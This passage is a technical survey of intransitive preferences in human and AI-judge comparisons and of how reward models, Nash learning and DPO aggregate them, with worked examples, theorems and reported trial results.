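People might also become more single-peaked by copying the rankings of politicians they support. The change was larger among those who learned most, which counts against this explanation, though such people may differ from other participants in other ways. The organisers may also have influenced the result, because briefing materials that compare energy sources by cost and pollution suggest an order to put them in. Someone who cares mainly about jobs might reasonably refuse to see the choice in those terms. In any case, there would be few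 cycles for discussion to remove if other groups are like the voters in Barbaro and Kurella's study.

### Cycles in people's judgements of AI

The findings from elections may not apply to people who compare AI responses. Responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and many other ways, and they have no equivalent of the left-right scale to put them in order. But nearly everyone may prefer a correct answer to a factual question over an incorrect one. Cycles are most plausible where good answers differ in kind, as with requests for advice or poetry.

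There is little direct evidence on how often majorities of human annotators form cycles. Finding a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and votes on all three pairs, so a dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain one. Researchers would also need almost 400 votes on a pair to be reasonably sure that a 55% majority is not due to chance, or about 1,200 votes for all three pairs.

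Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). The votes covered 32 chatbots but only 74 of the 496 possible pairs. If those pairs were spread at random, only about 16 of the 4,960 possible sets of three chatbots would have votes on all three pairs. Each vote also compares answers to a question the user chose, so a cycle could arise because one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry.

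Xing found that the votes had a circular part larger than chance would produce. As in the example with X, Y and Z, this can happen without a majority cycle. Xing suggests limited attention as a possible cause. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. If B's advantage over C is obvious but A's larger advantage over C is harder to notice, majorities may still rank the three correctly. But fewer people may prefer A to C than prefer B to C, and no set of scores can fit both that and the majority ranking.

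Some datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one built from responses rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers compared some pairs of responses by one quality and some by another, choosing the qualities so that the results formed a cycle. Such data can test whether a preference model can learn cycles, but they don't show how often people's preferences contain them.

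### Cycles in AI judges

Developers often replace human annotators with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses. A judge can easily compare every pair, so researchers have counted its cycles directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older OpenAI models on sets of three responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were intransitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three responses came from chatbots of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%, slightly below the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

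Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. When they combined the judgements across all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 chatbots contained no cycles. Some cycles appeared when they instead showed each pair only once, in a random order.

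In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases when newer models judged four responses to each prompt. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas deciding every pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in 62.5% of cases. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any intransitive group, in a test that compared many responses to each question. They also treated a pair as tied if the judge changed its answer when the two responses were shown in the opposite order, and such ties can link responses into large groups.

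Researchers disagree about whether these cycles are noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call them random errors, but their mathematical argument assumes that there is one true ranking and that the judge makes independent errors, so every cycle must contain an error. In a practical test, they discarded the judgements that conflicted with an estimated overall ranking and trained a language model on the rest. It scored 52.9% on a benchmark, compared with 51.6% when they kept all the judgements. Results varied by about one percentage point between training runs, so the improvement is weak evidence that the discarded judgements were mistakes.

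Their experiments with different instructions to the judge are more informative. Cycles appeared in 2.3% of cases under instructions that led the judge to declare more ties, compared with 6.7% under another set. Many of the cycles therefore probably arise when the judge has to choose between responses it can barely tell apart. The instructions that produced more ties also reduced the judge's accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%, so fewer cycles did not mean better judgements.

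Other explanations involve systematic causes. A judge with position bias makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Yu and colleagues suspect poor training data. When they trained a judge on data with the conflicts removed, their measure of intransitivity fell from 64% to 51%, but the judge's agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices may combine several coherent rankings, like those of the supervisor whose choice of meeting place depended on where she was teaching that day. Asking a judge the same questions several times, in different orders, would help distinguish these explanations.

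An AI judge's cycles, whatever their cause, are not evidence about people. Position bias could give a judge cycles that none of the people it imitates have, and training could make it consistent even if majorities of those people form cycles. Only people's own judgements can show whether majorities form cycles. Testing three responses to each of 100 prompts, with 400 votes on each pair, would take 120,000 votes, far fewer than the millions Chatbot Arena has already collected.

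## What is lost by optimising one score

A single score cannot represent a majority cycle, and it can also go against a majority when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, 60 people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X, so a majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y has the higher Borda score. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores Y about 0.305 above X and predicts that 58% of people prefer Y to X, when only 40% do.

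A developer who always gives the highest-scoring response will therefore choose Y. One can defend Y as the more broadly acceptable response, but its lead over X is harder to defend because it depends on Z. Y beats Z by 100 votes to none, which raises Y's average. Without Z in the data, X would score higher, although nobody ranks Z first and nobody's view of X and Y would have changed.

### Near-copies of a response

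Now suppose the language model writes several versions of X that differ only in a few words, and people are evenly split between them. The Borda scores, which determine the order of the fitted scores, change as follows:

| Versions of X | Score of each version of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

With four versions, X comes first. The majority gets its favourite response only because the language model happened to write it four times. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises naturally with language models, whose responses to a prompt tend to repeat a few answers in different words. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to detect.

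In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies, and proposed giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. Their method represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. Four versions of X would then share the weight that one version had. The method makes the scores stable, but it doesn't make them follow the majority. If X, Y and Z represent equal shares of the space, Y comes first however many versions of X there are. Someone also has to decide how to measure closeness, and a measure based on topic might treat a polite refusal and a rude one as copies.

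### Scores with a restricted form

So far, each response could be given any score, whatever the scores of the others. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the responses, so changing one score changes others too. As a result, it can give one response a higher score than another even when everyone prefers the other.

Suppose a response's score must equal some number θ times its length in hundreds of words. Of three responses with 100, 200 and 1,000 words, everyone prefers the 200-word one to the 100-word one, and prefers both to the 1,000-word one. The best fit is a θ of about −0.39, which gives scores of −0.39, −0.78 and −3.9 in order of length. The 100-word response scores highest, although everyone prefers the 200-word one. A positive θ would rank those two correctly but get the other two pairs wrong. Those other pairs also differ much more in length, so they influence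 θ more.

Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that scores that add up features with fixed weights can reverse a unanimous preference under the Bradley-Terry penalty and many similar ones. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the problem remains even if the score is a polynomial of the features of any fixed degree. They also found that a suitable balance of comparisons secures unanimous preferences. Later accounts differ on whether it can also secure majority rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues report that these can still fail, while *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the result as securing both with the right weights.

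Nasipuri and colleagues propose adding a separate correction to each response's score. They look for the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so a developer can use only the feature-based part of the score. For this reason, Nasipuri and colleagues also penalise that part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset that recorded individual annotators' preferences, this reduced violations by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

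These theorems take the features as given, whereas large reward models usually learn their features and scores together. The theorems prove that unanimity can fail, but not that it often fails in models people use.

### Strong optimisation

Small errors in a score can have large effects once developers train a language model on it. They maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model μ. Let the penalty be 1/β times the KL measure used in Nash learning, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation. When training has found the best probabilities π, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. This requires

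s(y) − (1/β) log(π(y) / μ(y))

to be the same for every response y, where s(y) is the score. Rearranging gives

π(y) = μ(y) × e^(β s(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the example with one version of X, suppose the reference model gives X, Y and Z equal probability. With β at 1, the trained model gives Y 51% of the time and X 38%. With β at 10, it gives Y 95% of the time and X 5%, although most people prefer X. Halpern and colleagues call such concentration on a few responses "preference collapse".

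The same formula magnifies random errors. Suppose people like two responses equally, but one scores 0.1 higher by chance. This gap corresponds to predicting that 52.5% of people prefer that response, and telling 52.5% from an even split would take roughly 1,500 votes. If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 50, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time.

Nash learning has a different problem when its penalty is weak, which is that it can make a response less likely after people raise it in their rankings. In the three-option example with majorities of 70, 65 and 55, the maximal lottery gives A a 37.5% chance. Suppose ten people who had ranked the options B, A, C now rank them A, B, C. A's majority over B grows from 70 to 80 and the other majorities stay the same. A's chance falls to 30%, because C needs a larger share to keep the lottery from losing to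 A. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that this can happen if and only if the penalty is below a certain level. When the penalty τ is 0.1 and the reference model gives all three options equal probability, the same change in rankings raises A's probability from 46% to 48%.

Holliday and colleagues prove that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) never has this problem. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula. Another advantage of DPO is that developers can train in stages without the order of the batches affecting the result, because each batch of comparisons multiplies a response's probability by some factor before rescaling. The order can affect the result in Nash learning.

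### The worst-case loss of welfare

All these failures concern the order in which people rank responses. Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that they pick x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−η (u(x) − u(y))))

The number η describes how reliably people pick the response they like better. If η is 10, someone picks a response that is 0.1 better for them 73% of the time.

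Suppose 70% of people have a utility of 0.1 for x and 0 for y, and the other 30% have a utility of 0 for x and 1 for y. About 51% of picks favour x, so both reward training and Nash learning choose x if there is no penalty. But the average utility is only 0.07 for x, compared with 0.30 for y. Nobody could tell this from the comparisons, because the picks would be practically the same if everyone liked x better by 0.005, in which case x would be the right choice.

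The distortion of a method measures this danger. It is the highest average utility that any choice could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case among all utilities that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 4 means that the method might achieve only a quarter of the possible welfare. Halpern and colleagues report the bounds that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025, which hold as η becomes large:

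| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Reward training without a penalty | At least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that gets one comparison from each annotator | At least about η/2 |

Therefore, no method can have a much better worst case than Nash learning, and reward training's worst case is at least about twice as bad. The bounds grow with η because people who choose very reliably pick a slightly better response almost as consistently as a much better one, so we can learn little from their choices about how much they care.

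Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same η and that their choices follow the formula. They also put everyone's utility on a common scale from 0 to 1, although choices alone don't provide a common unit for different people's utilities. The lower bound for reward training applies to prompts with at least three responses. For Nash learning, the guarantee extends to training with a penalty if we compare the result only with models that are no further from the reference model. All these figures describe the worst case, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

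Asking each person for a little more information may help more than changing the training method. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions.

### When a score follows the labels

Reward training has produced popular chatbots, which is surprising if it overrules majorities so easily. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation based on how developers collect data. To save money, developers usually ask only one annotator to compare each pair of responses. With one label per pair, the share of annotators who prefer a given response is either 0% or 100%, so the Borda count is a count of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, because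 every other response has lost at least once. If the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking too.

But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, who may disagree with most people. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and everyone prefers Y to Z. A separate randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. Most people prefer X to each alternative, but X wins both its comparisons and gets the highest score only 36% of the time. Y gets the highest score 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same score.

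A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If 60% of annotators prefer one style and 40% prefer another, a model that cannot memorise every label will tend towards the average, which again gives the Borda count.

If several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend Copeland's rule, which counts only the majority's choice on each pair and would put X first. The rule guarantees that the scores follow unanimous preferences and any majority ranking, provided that each response can have any score. In a cycle of three, the scores tie, so training keeps the probabilities of A, B and C in the same proportions as in the reference model.

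Dong and colleagues show that a reward model's features also determine which cycles it can detect. In their example, two-thirds majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the first and third responses have the same features, the model must give them the same score. The first beats the second two thirds of the time and the third beats it one third of the time, which averages to an even split, so every comparison looks like a tie. If the features distinguish all three responses, the model can detect the cycle.

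Hiding a cycle does not necessarily improve the predictions. The best fit to this cycle still gives all three responses equal scores, so the predictions stay the same. Dong and colleagues divide the error into two parts, one from confusing different responses and one from preferences no score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. Across three datasets, they often found the lowest total error with an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limited data or a limited way of calculating scores, since a model could otherwise leave the extra features unused and do no worse.

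How much it matters that a model misses a preference cycle depends on which differences between responses it fails to capture. If the three responses in the cycle are different wordings of the same answer, little is lost. If the model cannot distinguish an honest answer from a flattering one, that failure may matter more than the missed cycle.

### Trials of scores against pairwise methods

Several researchers have compared scores with models that can represent cycles. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the predicted preference between two responses depends on the sine of the angle between them, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle.

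However, no fourth point on the circle can beat all three. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, adding circles helps, but for any fixed number of circles there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member. The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score, so a clearly better response can beat the others by scoring higher, while they still form a cycle.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged. Their Best-of-Nash method generates many responses to a prompt, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and draws one from the maximal lottery. The table gives some of the results for the General Preference Model and Best-of-Nash:

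| Test | Bradley-Terry score | Pairwise method | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles, General Preference Model | 50% to 63% | 100% | Labels built from AI ratings |
| RewardBench, smaller model | 74.9% | 82.3% | Fixed labels |
| RewardBench, larger model | 90.6% | 91.9% | Fixed labels |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, all wins | 38.6% | 41.5% | GPT-4-turbo |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 40.4% | 39.0% | GPT-4-turbo |
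| HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash | 64.0% | 68.0% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

Tests on artificial cycles confirm that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle. A single score could hardly have done well on them. RewardBench compares one preferred response with one rejected response for each prompt, so a better result there cannot come from representing cycles correctly. It more likely comes from predicting ordinary preferences better.

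The two AlpacaEval rows come from the last round of one training run. Responses from the model trained with the General Preference Model were 65% longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. Across all twelve comparisons with this judge, the General Preference Model won more often than the Bradley-Terry model before length adjustment, but did worse in ten of them after it.

With a small language model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model scored 1.23% higher than the baseline on RewardBench 2. A language model trained with it reached an adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, well above models trained with either of the other two preference models. AI judges again decided the winners. The researchers also changed the training method to start with the ordinary scores and add the circular part gradually, so the improvement may not come from representing cycles.

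In the Best-of-Nash trial, Hosseini and colleagues also used the same preference model to pick the response with the highest Borda score. On HelpSteer2, this method won 67.9% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Best-of-Nash. On two other datasets, Best-of-Nash led by 1.0 and 3.1 points. Each test used only 100 prompts, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Best-of-Nash's four-point lead over the Bradley-Terry score may therefore come mostly from comparing responses side by side rather than from using a lottery.

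Hosseini and colleagues examined sets of 64 responses and found that in 73.8% of them, the response with the highest Borda score also beat each of the other 63. The maximal lottery picks that same response, so it adds nothing in these sets. Sets in which no response beat all the others made up at most 26.2% of the total, since that remainder also includes any sets in which one did but had a lower Borda score. If coin tosses had decided every pair, a response would almost never have beaten all the others.

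However, these were a trained model's predictions. Like an AI judge's choices, they are not evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles. None of these trials used human majority votes to judge the responses. Researchers who found cycles in people's preferences could measure what is lost by optimising one score if they asked other people to compare the responses that each method selects.
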